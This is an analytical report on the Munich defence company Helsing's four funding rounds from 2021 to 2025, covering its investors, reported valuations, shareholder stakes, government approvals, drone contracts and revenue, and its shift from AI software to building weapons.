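# Helsing's funding rounds, 2021 to 2025, and what they show about investment in European defence technology

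## The four rounds as Helsing and its investors announced them

Helsing is a defence technology company in Munich. It makes artificial intelligence (AI) software for fighter aircraft, artillery and other weapons, and since late 2024 it has also sold strike drones of its own design. It sells only to countries that it regards as democracies. Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded the company in early 2021. Investors agreed to put €1,361.5 million into it in four funding rounds between November 2021 and June 2025.

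Reil left a biology doctorate at Oxford in 2001 to start NaturalMotion, which made animation software for games and films, and sold it thirteen years later to the games company Zynga for $527 million. Scherf had been a partner at the consultancy McKinsey and spent two years as a special adviser in the German defence ministry. Köhler had worked on medical AI, and said that detecting drones takes similar methods to finding cancer in CT scans. Contrary Research traces the company's origins to Reil's alarm at the weak Western response when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and to a protest by Google employees against a Pentagon contract in 2018. Reil wondered who would do such work if Google's best engineers would not.

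The company's first product was a software platform that combines data from a vehicle's many sensors into a single view of the surroundings for the crew. Later products include Altra, which coordinates reconnaissance drones and artillery, and Centaur, an AI pilot for combat aircraft. In November 2026 Helsing launched Clarity, which combines satellite, radar and other data to find potential military targets. Stenlund (2026), in *Helsing utmanar Palantir med nytt militärsystem*, described it as a European alternative to the American firm Palantir's Maven system. Two weeks later Colliander (2026), in *Daniel Eks försvarsbolag uppges sikta på sitt största förvärv hittills*, cited a report in the German business daily Handelsblatt that Helsing was considering buying Destinus, a Dutch maker of cruise missiles.

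### How a funding round works

A young company that earns little can pay for its growth by selling newly issued shares. Each sale is called a funding round. The first, small round is usually called the seed round, and the larger ones that follow are called Series A, Series B and so on. The lead investor negotiates the terms and usually invests the most, and others then join. Most buyers are venture capital firms, which invest other people's money in young companies and hope to sell the shares later at a profit. A strategic investor is an operating company that buys a stake partly for the business relationship.

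An invented company has 8 million shares, of which its founder holds 4.8 million, or 60 percent. The company and a lead investor agree that the business is worth €40 million before the investment. This pre-money valuation sets the share price at €5, so the investor pays €10 million for 2 million new shares. The new cash raises the company's value on paper to €50 million, the post-money valuation. The investor now owns 20 percent of the 10 million shares. The founder still has 4.8 million shares, but they now make up 48 percent of the company instead of 60, a reduction called dilution. The founder's stake is still worth €24 million, because 48 percent of €50 million equals 60 percent of €40 million.

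An outsider who knows only that the company raised €10 million cannot work out its valuation or the share the investors bought. At a pre-money valuation of €10 million, for example, that investment would have bought half the company.

### The amounts and the investors

Law firms are the best sources on Helsing's earliest funding. Raue (2022), which advised the investment company Prima Materia, put the seed round at €8.5 million, and YPOG (2021), which advised Helsing, gave the terms of the Series A. Helsing announced the later rounds in its own releases: the Series B in Helsing (2023), the Series C in Helsing (2024) and the Series D in Helsing (2025). Munich Startup's *Helsing* identified two of the seed investors, Robert Gentz and Rubin Ritter of the online retailer Zalando. Taylor Wessing (2023), the law firm of the Series B's lead investor, listed Prima Materia and the Berlin venture firm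 La Famiglia as participants in that round, while Helsing's release named only General Catalyst and the Swedish arms maker Saab.

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Spring 2021 | €8.5m | Not announced | Include Robert Gentz and Rubin Ritter | Not announced |
| Series A | November 2021 | €102.5m | Prima Materia (€100m) | Existing British, French and German shareholders | Enlarge a team of over 70; speed up product development |
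| Series B | 14 September 2023 | €209m | General Catalyst | Saab, Prima Materia, La Famiglia | Grow in France, Germany and the UK; core technology |
| Series C | 11 July 2024 | €450m | General Catalyst | Elad Gil, Accel, Saab, Lightspeed, Plural, Greenoaks | Product development and research, with a focus on European sovereignty and NATO's eastern flank |
| Series D | 17 June 2025 | €600m | Prima Materia | Lightspeed, Accel, Plural, General Catalyst, Saab, BDT & MSD Partners | European technological sovereignty; "all-domain" defence |

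The four rounds, Series A to D, add up to €1,361.5 million, and the seed money brings the total to €1,370 million. The Series B and the Series C were each roughly twice the size of the round before, and the Series D was a third larger than the Series C. The last two rounds raised €1,050 million, or 77 percent of the four-round total. They came eleven months apart, both more than two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

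### Series A: ethical AI and a team of 70

The Series A was in effect Daniel Ek's decision. Prima Materia supplied €100 million of the €102.5 million, and existing shareholders added the rest. Ek, co-founder of the music streaming company Spotify and its chief executive at the time, had set up Prima Materia with Shakil Khan, an early Spotify investor, according to Benzinga's *Spotify's $694M Bet On AI War Tech*. In 2020 Ek had promised to invest €1 billion of his own money in European technology companies over ten years, and the Helsing investment equalled a tenth of that. He complained that well-educated Europeans were leaving for the United States. According to ITPro's *Spotify CEO to invest €1bn to 'protect EU startups from US buyers'*, he cited the AI laboratory DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, as a European company sold too early. Prima Materia and Ek also backed the battery maker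 Northvolt and the steel company H2 Green Steel.

Explaining his investment in November 2021, in remarks that appear in Music Business Worldwide's *Daniel Ek poured €100m into Helsing AI last year*, Ek called AI a technology that would shape social progress and argued that Europe could lead in building it in "an ethical, transparent, and responsible manner". He did not mention weapons or any threat to Europe.

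Helsing was more direct about its market. In the statement that Silicon Canals reproduced, Scherf argued that democracies were struggling to gain an advantage in information and that this was "fundamentally a technology problem". The company planned to use the money to expand its team of over 70 researchers, engineers and military specialists and to speed up work on its platform. (YPOG's wording makes clear that Helsing already employed the 70, though Munich Startup reported the number as a hiring target.) It also planned to open a French subsidiary alongside its offices in Germany and Britain. It promised software whose workings people could trace and explain, and said it would serve only countries that met "the highest democratic standards". To apply that rule, Helsing first relied on the Economist's Democracy Index, found that it left some cases unclear, and then held company-wide ethics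 workshops to inform the founders, who make the final decision.

General Catalyst's later article *Our Investment in Helsing* suggests how the €100 million changed the company. It credits Ek and Prima Materia with urging Helsing to hire the best people it could find and to work on critical needs instead of short-term revenue. General Catalyst was by then a shareholder and had an interest in promoting Helsing, but its account is consistent with the company's growth. Saab put Helsing's staff at about 220 in September 2023, three times the 2021 figure.

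The announcement also came well before the deal was complete. The German government screens foreign purchases of stakes in sensitive companies, and in late January 2022 Raue said the investment was still awaiting approval. Russia invaded Ukraine four weeks later. Ek had made his commitment before then, when few venture investors wanted to invest in defence.

### Series B: software only

By September 2023 Helsing had German government contracts and staff working in Ukraine. Its release still mentioned democracy and ethics, but the founders now talked about success. Reil called the round "a vote of confidence in Europe", and Scherf saw it as validation by a leading global investor. Helsing described its approach as "software-only", meaning it would pay for its own research and put its AI into weapons that other companies built. It planned to spend the new capital on its business in France,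 Germany and Britain and, more vaguely, on "core technology initiatives".

That approach suited Saab, which makes the Gripen fighter. Saab invested €75 million, or 36 percent of the round, and signed a cooperation agreement that was to begin with electronic warfare and surveillance for fighter aircraft. Its chief executive, Micael Johansson, expected Helsing's AI to improve products that Saab already sold. Saab could therefore gain even if the shares never rose in value, so its investment is weaker evidence that the shares were a good buy than a venture fund's would be.

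The lead investor, General Catalyst, is an American venture capital firm that also has offices in Europe and India. FF News' *About General Catalyst* puts its portfolio at more than 700 companies, including Airbnb, Stripe and Anduril, the American defence company that observers most often compare with Helsing. Earlier in 2023 the firm had set out an investment thesis called "global resilience". General Catalyst's *Building Globally Resilient Systems for a New World Order* argues that rivalry between great powers would lead countries to put safety and control ahead of efficiency in industries such as defence, energy and semiconductors. It adds that whoever rebuilt those industries would benefit the public and might also earn larger returns than venture capital had made in earlier decades.

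General Catalyst applied the thesis to Helsing by arguing first that every region needs its own defence companies. France, Germany and Britain together spent more than €160 billion a year on defence, and the firm believed that software's share of defence spending would grow from single-digit to double-digit percentages within a decade. Even if budgets stayed flat, a tenth of that sum would be a market of €16 billion a year. Helsing was also willing to work with the established arms makers, which the firm considered a faster way into the market than competing with them. Helsing had won its first "program of record", a contract that a government has approved and budgeted, two years and two months after its founding, compared with three years for Anduril. The argument depends most on the software forecast, which General Catalyst offered as a belief, without data.

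In the same thesis, General Catalyst promised not to invest in "'day one' offensive systems used to take first action". Helsing later began to build strike drones, and General Catalyst kept investing. A drone that Ukraine or Estonia uses against an invader does not plainly break the promise, but whether the promise is kept depends on who fires first, which an investor cannot control.

### Series C: NATO's eastern flank

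Ten months later General Catalyst led another round, this one of €450 million, and several new American and European funds joined it. Börsen-Zeitung's *AI for warfare pushes ESG to one side* called it the largest known investment in a German start-up that year. Helsing announced the round in the week of NATO's Washington summit and said the money would go to product development and research, above all for "capabilities to secure European sovereignty including protecting the NATO Eastern Flank". The company had just opened a branch in Estonia, and in the same month it announced plans to invest €70 million in Baltic defence projects over three years. That is one of the few concrete spending plans from the whole period, though Helsing did not present it as a fixed share of the new capital.

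In the release, the founders wrote about "large-scale R&D and capabilities across all domains", meaning land, air and sea, and stressed speed. The term "software-only" no longer appeared.

General Catalyst's case had become more political. In *Re-emphasizing Our Conviction in Helsing*, the firm argued that Europe had neglected defence for decades and could not produce world-leading AI companies if its democracies were in danger. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, the firm's head of Europe, was the main advocate of this view. She had founded La Famiglia, which joined forces with General Catalyst a month after the Series B (General Catalyst, *Our Growing Family*, 2023). When Lewin asked her what made Helsing exciting (*General Catalyst partner and Helsing, Mistral board member Jeannette zu Fürstenberg*, 2024), she said that existing weapons could not communicate with one another and had not been built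 for production at scale. She argued that the founders had seen this before the invasion of Ukraine. She also gave a more practical reason: selling to the German state means winning over first the military and then parliament, and Scherf knew the ministry from the inside.

Two of General Catalyst's claims from 2024 need correction or at least care. It wrote that it had backed the Helsing team "since inception", but White & Case, its law firm for a later round, dates its investment from the Series B in 2023. General Catalyst was probably counting an earlier investment by La Famiglia, since zu Fürstenberg named Helsing as an example when she spoke of seeding companies and then watching them "float away". The second claim is about speed. In 2023 the claim was that Helsing had reached a program of record faster than Anduril, but by July 2024 General Catalyst was calling it the fastest new defence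 company "in history", again without listing the companies it had compared.

### Series D: technological sovereignty

Prima Materia returned as lead investor for the €600 million round of June 2025. Helsing put "European technological sovereignty" in the headline of its release, and Ek wrote of an urgent need for technology that would secure Europe's "strategic autonomy and security readiness". Sovereignty had been one aim of the research budget in the Series C release, and it was now the reason for the round. The June release gave no plan for the money beyond leadership in "all-domain defence innovation".

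Ek was more specific in an interview with the Financial Times. *Spotify CEO Daniel Ek becomes chairman of AI military start-up* (Ross, 2025) quotes him as saying that "AI, mass and autonomy" were now driving the battlefield in Ukraine, and that this had brought the financing forward. By mass he meant large numbers of weapons. He added that Helsing was turning from a software company into "an all-domain, AI software and hardware company". That shift explains the size of the round better than anything in the release, because a company that builds weapons needs far more capital than one that writes code. Ek's argument had also changed since 2021, when he presented the investment as a matter of responsible AI.

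Some coverage made Ek's part look larger than the evidence supports. Benzinga's headline credited the entire $694 million to Spotify, which did not invest. Prima Materia led the round, but neither it nor Helsing announced how much of the €600 million Prima Materia invested. Helsing described only one investor as new, the American merchant bank BDT & MSD Partners.

### Ek's seat on the board

Accounts of Ek's position at Helsing differ. In November 2021 YPOG reported that he was joining the "advisory board", Silicon Canals the "Board" and Munich Startup the "board of directors". These were probably three names for one body. Helsing was then a GmbH, a German private limited company run by managing directors. A small GmbH needs no other board, but start-ups often create an advisory board to give their investors a say. Helsing (2022) called the body the board of directors when Tom Enders, the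 former head of Airbus, joined it in March 2022.

By the Series B Ek was "co-chairman", and in the Series D release he signed as "Chairman". Ross reported the second title as a new appointment, but it was more likely a loose use of the term, because in July 2026 Helsing (2026) named Ek and Enders as co-chairmen of a board that "remains unchanged". Between those two dates the company had changed its legal form. Hogan Lovells (2025) advised it on a new holding company, an SE, which is a type of public company under European law, and Helsing's *Dedication To Mission* now lists an administrative board. Reports of Ek's title still differed after the change. In November 2026 Stenlund called him the chairman, while Colliander, writing for the same Swedish news site, called him one of two.

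Ek's title matters mainly for the Series D, because he helped to chair the company selling the shares and controlled the investor that led the purchase. A buyer wants a low price, but a chairman who already owns a large stake has reason to prefer a high one. Helsing did not explain in its release how it handled this conflict. BDT & MSD Partners, which was investing in Helsing for the first time, and the other funds provided some outside check on the terms, but no new investor had led a round since General Catalyst in 2023.

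### What the parties did not announce

The amounts are well supported. Lawyers on both sides of the Series A put Prima Materia's share at €100 million, and the Series B's lead investor and its lawyers confirmed Helsing's total for that round. The timing is less certain, because Helsing announced the Series A, C and D while they still needed official approval.

Only two individual investments have a published size: Prima Materia's €100 million in 2021 and Saab's €75 million in 2023. Together they make up 13 percent of the €1,361.5 million raised in the four rounds. No release broke down the planned spending by product or year.

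The announcements of these four rounds by Helsing and its lawyers also left out the company's valuation. Tech.eu's *Helsing raises €600M, more than doubling valuation to €12BN* (2025) noted that the €12 billion figure newspapers gave for the Series D came first from the Financial Times. Helsing could have published a valuation, as it did for its Series E in July 2026. Everyone who wrote these announcements had an interest in attracting customers, recruits and the next investors, and a private company may choose which numbers to publish for that purpose. Saab, as a listed company, had to disclose its purchase under EU market abuse rules, so its September 2023 release states that it paid €75 million for 5 percent of Helsing.

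## What Helsing was worth and who owned it

Saab's price of €75 million for 5 percent of Helsing implies that the company was worth €1.5 billion in September 2023. This is the only valuation from the four rounds based on a buyer's own disclosure. The others came from newspapers and databases, and most were not labelled as pre-money or post-money.

### The reported valuations

Nordic9's *Helsing to raise €102.5 million in a round backed by Prima Materia* gives a valuation of €400 million for the Series A without naming a source. If that was the post-money value, the investors' €102.5 million bought 25.6 percent of the company. If it was pre-money, Helsing was worth €502.5 million after the round and they bought 20.4 percent. ONE, a Spanish government database of start-ups, lists €298 million, which is about €400 million minus the money raised. That supports the post-money reading, although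 ONE may have calculated its figure by assuming that reading.

The German commercial register suggests a higher valuation. According to the notices copied in Implisense's *Helsing GmbH*, the shareholders voted on 21 October 2021 to raise the share capital, the nominal value of all shares, by €7,500 to €42,437. The new shares therefore made up 17.7 percent of the total. If the Series A investors received exactly these shares for their €102.5 million, Helsing was worth about €580 million afterwards. The date fits, since Helsing announced the round the following month, but the notice does not identify the buyers. The Series A investors may also have bought existing shares, or received more new ones later.

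Helsing declined to disclose its valuation after the Series B, according to Sifted's *Defence startup Helsing raises €209m in Series B round* (2023). The Financial Times' *Defence tech start-up Helsing raises funds at €1.5bn valuation from Saab* (2023) gave €1.5 billion in its headline, and SiliconANGLE's *Amid AI funding surge, defense technology startup Helsing raises €209M* (2023) described that figure as pre-money. Adding the €209 million raised gives a post-money valuation of about €1.7 billion. This would explain why Feigl's *Helsing closes further funding round and becomes Munich’s next unicorn* (2023) reports both €1.5 billion, from Munich Startup's own data, and €1.7 billion, from Handelsblatt. McKay's *Helsing Becomes Europe's Largest AI Defense Unicorn with $223 Million Funding Round* gives a post-money valuation of $1.8 billion, which is also about €1.7 billion.

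The reported valuation for the Series C came from Bloomberg. *Defense technology startup Helsing raises €450M at reported €5B valuation* (SiliconANGLE, 2024) gives it as €5 billion and Silicon Canals gives it as €4.9 billion, probably because of rounding and currency conversion. About €4.95 billion is a reasonable working figure. Neither outlet stated whether the valuation included the new money, but a pre-money valuation of €4.5 billion plus the €450 million raised would give exactly €4.95 billion, which slightly suggests that it did.

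The Financial Times's sources for the €12 billion Series D valuation were people familiar with the matter, according to Baird Maritime's *Defence start-up Helsing secures €600m in new investment round*, which printed the amount in dollars, apparently by mistake. *Defence unicorn Helsing raises €600m led by Daniel Ek’s Prima Materia* (Sraders, 2025) says that Sifted confirmed the figure in euros, but doesn't say whether it was pre-money or post-money. *Helsing is now Europe’s biggest defence tech startup* (Lunden, 2026) describes the $18 billion valuation for the Series E, a year later, as post-money.

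| Round | Reported valuation | Share sold if post-money | Share sold if pre-money | Rise in share price since the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, 2021 | €400m | 25.6% | 20.4% | Not known |
| Series B, 2023 | €1.5bn | 13.9% | 12.2% | 3.0 to 3.8 times |
| Series C, 2024 | About €4.95bn | 9.1% | 8.3% | 2.6 to 2.9 times |
| Series D, 2025 | €12bn | 5.0% | 4.8% | 2.1 to 2.4 times |

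The last column treats the Series B figure as pre-money, as SiliconANGLE reported it. The new share price as a multiple of the old one is the new round's pre-money valuation divided by the previous round's post-money valuation. If the Series C and Series D valuations are post-money, the share price rose to 2.6 times its Series B level in the Series C (€4.5 billion divided by €1.709 billion) and to 2.3 times its Series C level in the Series D (€11.4 billion divided by €4.95 billion). Each increase took less than a year.

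Comparing headline valuations exaggerates the rise in Helsing's share price, because part of each increase is cash that new investors paid in. The reported valuation rose thirtyfold from the Series A to the Series D. If the valuations reported for the last two rounds include the new money, the share price rose 18- to 23-fold, depending on whether the €400 million Series A valuation also did. SiliconANGLE made a similar mistake in 2024 when it wrote that Helsing had more than tripled in value since the Series B. That is true only relative to €1.5 billion, which SiliconANGLE had reported as the company's value before the Series B money.

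The share of Helsing that investors bought in the Series D is less certain than the table suggests. Sraders, citing the Financial Times, described the €600 million as a mix of traditional equity and other financing. If €200 million of it had been loans, for instance, the other €400 million would have bought 3.3 percent of a company worth €12 billion.

Some of the early rise probably reflects investors' changing attitude to defence more than progress at Helsing. Reil told Sifted that venture firms were reluctant to invest in defence in March 2021, so the founders had to raise money from individuals, family offices and various funds. He said the "pendulum has swung almost entirely the other way" since the invasion of Ukraine.

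### Why Saab's 5 percent does not fit

At a post-money valuation of €1,709 million, Saab's €75 million would have bought 4.4 percent of Helsing. A 5 percent stake would have cost about €85 million.

The press may have got its €1.5 billion by dividing Saab's €75 million by 5 percent. That would make it a post-money figure mislabelled as pre-money, and Helsing would have been worth only €1.29 billion before the round. Handelsblatt's €1.7 billion would then be wrong too. Rounding could also explain the gap, though only just. A pre-money valuation of €1.455 billion rounds up to €1.5 billion and would have given Saab 4.51 percent, which rounds up to 5. Saab might also have calculated its stake before Helsing issued the other investors' shares, or paid a lower price in return for the cooperation agreement. Nobody has confirmed any of these explanations.

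Saab's later holding is consistent with a starting stake of either 5 percent or 4.4 percent, because the company bought more shares in the Series C. Its law firm, Baker McKenzie (2024), announced the purchase but not the amount. By January 2025 Saab owned 5.31 percent. At a post-money valuation of €4.95 billion, reaching that level would have cost about €38 million if Saab started with 5 percent, or about €65 million if it started with 4.4 percent.

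### The owners in January 2025

A German GmbH must file a list of its shareholders with the public commercial register. Sifted used Helsing's list from late January 2025 to rank the company's ten largest owners, excluding Helsing itself. All three founders held their shares through a UG, a small form of GmbH, as founders often do.

| Owner | Who is behind it | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Prima Materia (two vehicles) | Daniel Ek and Shakil Khan | 16.83% |
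| Praetorian Investments & Advisory UG | Gundbert Scherf | 14.68% |
| Niklas Köhler UG | Niklas Köhler | 14.55% |
| Rare Pine Holdings UG | Torsten Reil | 14.37% |
| General Catalyst | American venture capital firm | 11.94% |
| Saab | Swedish arms maker | 5.31% |
| Cosmic Bet 3 | Fund of the American investor Elad Gil | 3.45% |
| Finance 1805 SA | A client of the Swiss bank Pictet | 2.5% |
| Accel (three funds) | Venture capital firm | 2.22% |
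| Lightspeed | American venture capital firm | 1.36% |

The founders' three vehicles together held 43.6 percent, no longer a majority, although Reil also owned some shares in his own name. The three vehicles and Prima Materia together held 60.4 percent. The ten owners held about 87 percent of the company. The remainder included a 0.70 percent stake held by La Famiglia, which had become part of General Catalyst.

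Helsing would not comment on the list, but Prima Materia and Saab confirmed their stakes. Pictet corrected one entry, saying its client held 2.5 percent, not the 3.04 percent in the filing. The client had probably sold some of its shares, because issuing new shares would also have diluted Prima Materia and Saab. A sale of existing shares, called a secondary sale, brings the company no money.

### Checking the valuations against the list

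Prima Materia's stake helps show whether the €400 million valuation was pre-money or post-money. Its €100 million bought 25 percent of Helsing if the valuation was post-money, or 19.9 percent if it was pre-money. The Series B then reduced every existing owner's stake to 87.8 percent of its previous size (€1,500 million divided by €1,709 million), and the Series C reduced what remained to 90.9 percent of its size (€4,500 million divided by €4,950 million). After both rounds, Prima Materia would have owned about 20 percent on the post-money reading and 15.9 percent on the pre-money one, compared with the 16.83 percent it actually owned.

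The pre-money reading fits better. Prima Materia also took part in the Series B, and a purchase of about €18 million in that round would account for the difference. On the post-money reading, its stake must have fallen by a further three percentage points, and by more once the Series B purchase is counted. Prima Materia could have sold shares, or Helsing could have issued many to its staff. The share issue of October 2021 would imply a smaller starting stake, about 17 percent, and Prima Materia would then have needed to invest some €58 million in the Series B to reach the percentage on file.

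The later investors' holdings are harder to explain. General Catalyst, Saab, Gil, Accel and Lightspeed, none of which had announced an investment before the Series B, together owned 24.3 percent. But the new shares from the Series B and Series C should have made up only about 20.2 percent of the company by then, or 21.8 percent if the valuations are read as pre- or post-money in whichever combination gives investors the most shares. Prima Materia, La Famiglia, Plural and Greenoaks also bought some of those new shares.

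The five investors must therefore have acquired some of their shares another way, or paid less for them than the reported valuations imply. Secondary sales are the most likely explanation, and Sifted warned that such deals might have changed the stakes on its list. General Catalyst could also have taken over shares that La Famiglia had bought earlier. If the difference of about four percentage points came from secondary sales, those shares would have been worth about €200 million at the Series C price. That money would have gone to earlier owners rather than into Helsing's research or factories.

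No comparable list is available for the Series D. Prima Materia would have had to buy 16.83 percent of the new shares to keep its percentage, which would have cost about €101 million if the whole €600 million was equity. Baird Maritime reported that Prima Materia doubled its investment in Helsing. If that refers to the money it had put in, it invested at least €100 million more, roughly enough to prevent dilution.

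### Government approval

Germany's federal economics ministry screens foreign investors. According to Latham & Watkins, which advised Elad Gil, the Series C needed the ministry's approval. Under Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance, a foreign buyer of at least 10 percent of the votes in a company that develops or makes military goods must notify the ministry and wait for clearance, even if the buyer is from another EU country. A smaller stake can also require clearance if it comes with comparable influence, such as extra board seats or veto rights.

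The parties mentioned a pending approval for the other three rounds but not for the Series B, and the 10 percent threshold may explain why. Prima Materia bought far more than 10 percent in the Series A. In the Series B, Saab bought about 5 percent, and General Catalyst would have acquired less than 9 percent even if it had supplied all of the other €134 million. General Catalyst had reached 11.94 percent by January 2025, so it probably crossed the threshold with the Series C. Accel and Lightspeed were also on the shareholder list by then, which indicates that the Series C had been completed.

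It is less clear which approvals the Series D needed. Chambers, a legal directory, published an announcement that mentioned only "certain approvals", which could include competition clearance. The law firm BLOMSTEIN, which also advised Helsing on earlier rounds, assigned both foreign-investment and merger-control lawyers to the Series E.

### The change to a European Company

Helsing entered its new holding company, the SE, in the commercial register on 2 June 2025, fifteen days before it announced the Series D. Helsing (2025) said the new structure would make it easier to manage the company's international business. The investors presumably exchanged their shares in the GmbH for shares in the SE. Helsing may have used a ready-made shell company. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, links to an accounts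 file with "Platinum 11 SE" in its name.

The change to an SE effectively ended the public list of Helsing's shareholders. German law requires a GmbH to file such a list, but an SE based in Germany largely follows the rules for stock corporations, which keep their own shareholder registers and do not have to publish them. If Helsing GmbH continues as a subsidiary, its list needs to name only its direct owner. An SE must still file the names of subscribers to new shares when it registers a capital increase, so some information about later rounds can become public, but those filings do not cover sales of existing shares.

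Outsiders therefore have less information to check later statements about ownership. In July 2026 White & Case said that Helsing remained majority European-owned. This is plausible, because the founders' vehicles, Prima Materia and Saab alone held 65.7 percent in January 2025, but no full shareholder list from 2026 is available to confirm it.

### Why €12 billion is not a market price

A post-money valuation multiplies the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares in the company. If the €12 billion was post-money, the newest shares made up at most 5 percent of Helsing, and the valuation is accurate only if the other shares were worth the same price. Nobody tested that by trying to sell the whole company. The shares do not trade on an exchange, and the German government can block some potential buyers.

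The newest shares are often worth more than the others because they carry special rights. Venture investors commonly get the right to recover their money before other shareholders receive anything if someone buys the company. For example, the Series D investors might have paid €600 million for 5 percent of Helsing with such a right. If a buyer later acquired the company for €3 billion, a quarter of its earlier valuation, they would recover the full €600 million instead of €150 million, and the other shareholders would divide the remaining €2.4 billion. Investors with this protection can accept a higher price than they would pay for a founder's ordinary shares. Helsing and its investors have not announced which rights came with the shares in any of the four rounds.

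The stakes on file also show the size of Ek's conflict of interest in the Series D. Excluding any new purchase, the value of Prima Materia's 16.83 percent rose from about €830 million at the Series C valuation to about €1.9 billion at the Series D price, a paper gain of more than €1 billion.

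## Contracts and accounts set against the valuations

Investors valued Helsing at €400 million in November 2021 on the strength of its team and plan. Its revenue in 2022 was €1.2 million, according to *Helsing*, a profile by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Revenue rose to €9.6 million in 2023, the latest year in the profile. Sacra attributes both figures to Helsing's German annual accounts but does not say whether they include the foreign subsidiaries.

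| Round | Reported valuation | Main business known at the time | Nearest available revenue | Valuation as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, 2021 | €400m | No large order | €1.2m (2022) | 333 |
| Series B, 2023 | €1.5bn | Two combat-aircraft programmes; work in Ukraine | €9.6m (2023) | 156 |
| Series C, 2024 | About €4.95bn | The same | €9.6m (2023) | 516 |
| Series D, 2025 | €12bn | 10,000 drones for Ukraine; a German trial order | Not available for 2024 or 2025 | Not known |

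### The orders behind each round

Helsing won work on both aircraft programmes in the summer before the Series B. In June 2023 Germany chose Helsing and Saab for the Eurofighter's electronic-warfare upgrade, which helps the jet detect and counter enemy radar. Helsing's part is Cirra, software that recognises radars even when their operators change the signal to disguise them. In August Helsing won work on the AI infrastructure for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a planned European system of crewed fighters and drones. The dates suggest that the Eurofighter upgrade was probably the "program of record" that General Catalyst praised.

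Winning a place in a programme brought Helsing little money at first. Sacra dates its large Eurofighter contract with Saab's German subsidiary to November 2025, 29 months after the selection and five months after the Series D. The two companies gave the contract's value only as a "three-digit million" sum in euros, spread over three years. At the lower end of €100 million, that is about €33 million a year.

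Helsing had also worked in Ukraine since 2022 and held classified contracts, so outsiders could not see all of its business. But a company has to include income from classified work in its total revenue. If the accounts cover the companies that held those contracts, classified work brought in less than €9.6 million in 2023. Helsing may have held larger contracts that it had not yet delivered on.

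The threefold rise in valuation between the Series B and the Series C is the hardest to match to public orders. In 2024 Helsing signed a deal to supply Ukraine with 4,000 HF-1 strike drones, an earlier model it built with a Ukrainian company. Kyiv Post gives only the year of the deal, so it may have come after the Series C in July. Investors in that round could presumably see unpublished orders and forecasts.

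Helsing's order book had changed by the Series D. Helsing (2025) announced in February that it was making 6,000 of its new HX-2 drones for Ukraine, on top of the 4,000 HF-1s. In April the German defence ministry confirmed that it had bought "a large number" of attack drones from two manufacturers for trials with its troops, according to Calibre Defence's *Germany orders loitering munitions from Stark and Helsing*. Fiorenza's *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms* reports that Helsing confirmed the order only in July, three weeks after it announced the round.

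### From software to weapons

Helsing (2024) presented the HX-2 in December, five months after the Series C. The electric drone has four forward-facing propellers, weighs about 12 kilograms and can fly up to 100 kilometres. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area, proposes targets to a human operator and then flies into the one the operator approves. Helsing says its AI lets the drone keep working when an enemy jams its signals, and that one person can control several at once.

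Sacra reports that the first factory opened in late 2024 with a capacity of 1,000 drones a month. A factory takes time to plan, so at least some Series C investors probably knew they were no longer financing a software company.

In June 2025, the month of the Series D, Helsing announced that it would buy Grob Aircraft, a German aircraft maker with about 275 employees, more than Helsing had at the time of its Series B. The same month, it announced test flights in which its AI pilot, Centaur, flew a Saab Gripen E fighter. With Grob, Helsing could put its pilot software into its own airframe. It has since designed the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat aircraft that it wants to have in service within about four years.

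Under a traditional "cost-plus" defence contract, the state pays the manufacturer's expenses and adds a margin, typically 5 to 10 percent, so the manufacturer takes little risk. Helsing pays for development itself and offers a finished product at a fixed price. According to Sacra, the company aims for margins of 40 to 50 percent. If no state buys the product, Helsing's investors lose the money spent on developing it.

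Software companies that work this way mainly have to pay engineers, and another copy of a program costs almost nothing. A drone maker also needs factories, test aircraft and parts for every unit. If each drone cost €35,000 to make, the factory built 1,000 a month and customers paid six months after production, Helsing would have €210 million tied up in drones that customers had not yet paid for, slightly more than it raised in its Series B. A design change could make some of that stock worthless.

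Helsing has continued to develop weapons before states order them, which Industriemagazin's *3,4 Milliarden Euro gegen die alte Rüstungsindustrie*, from October 2026, describes as the core of its strategy. That month, the company began offering two new interceptor missiles against attack drones at under $100,000 per missile, Sprenger (2026) reported in *Helsing unveils interceptor missiles designed to chase Russia’s fast-flying Geran drones*.

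### Revenue, staff and one subsidiary's accounts

Helsing's revenue in 2023 could not have paid for its staff. It was €9.6 million, or about €44,000 for each of its roughly 220 employees, which is less than a software engineer in Munich costs an employer. In its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, Helsing ranked "other" as its main source of finance for 2023, which presumably means investors' money, followed by business activity and public grants. The grants included almost €4 million from the European Union for research on common standards for combat aircraft.

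Neither the register entry nor Sacra's profile gives the group's loss or cash balance. The register holds the notes to one set of 2024 accounts, Helsing's *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2024*, but these cover only the subsidiary Helsing Germany GmbH. The subsidiary had an average of 30 employees that year, and its accumulated loss of €49.3 million is a poor guide to the whole group's result.

The subsidiary's accounts are still useful evidence of orders. At the end of 2024 it held €67.4 million in advance payments from customers, seven times the revenue that Sacra gives for 2023. Nearly all of it fell due within a year, which suggests that Helsing expected to deliver the goods in 2025. Advance payments become revenue only on delivery, so revenue probably grew sharply after 2023. The 2023 figure is therefore a poor basis for judging the €12 billion valuation, which is 1,250 times as large, because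 Helsing was a small software company that year and had become a drone manufacturer two years later.

Advances also mean that production ties up less of investors' money. They did not cover all of the subsidiary's costs, because it owed another €41.3 million to its shareholders, presumably the parent company. Some of the money from the funding rounds probably reached the drone business through such loans.

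### The German order for the HX-2

Germany's first large order for attack drones came eight months after the Series D. On 25 February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved contracts worth €268 million each for Helsing and Stark Defence, a Berlin start-up, according to Defense News' *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one-way attack drones* (2026). Other reports give €269 million or €270 million because of rounding. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* puts Helsing's share at 4,300 drones, or about €62,000 each. The drones are for the German brigade in Lithuania.

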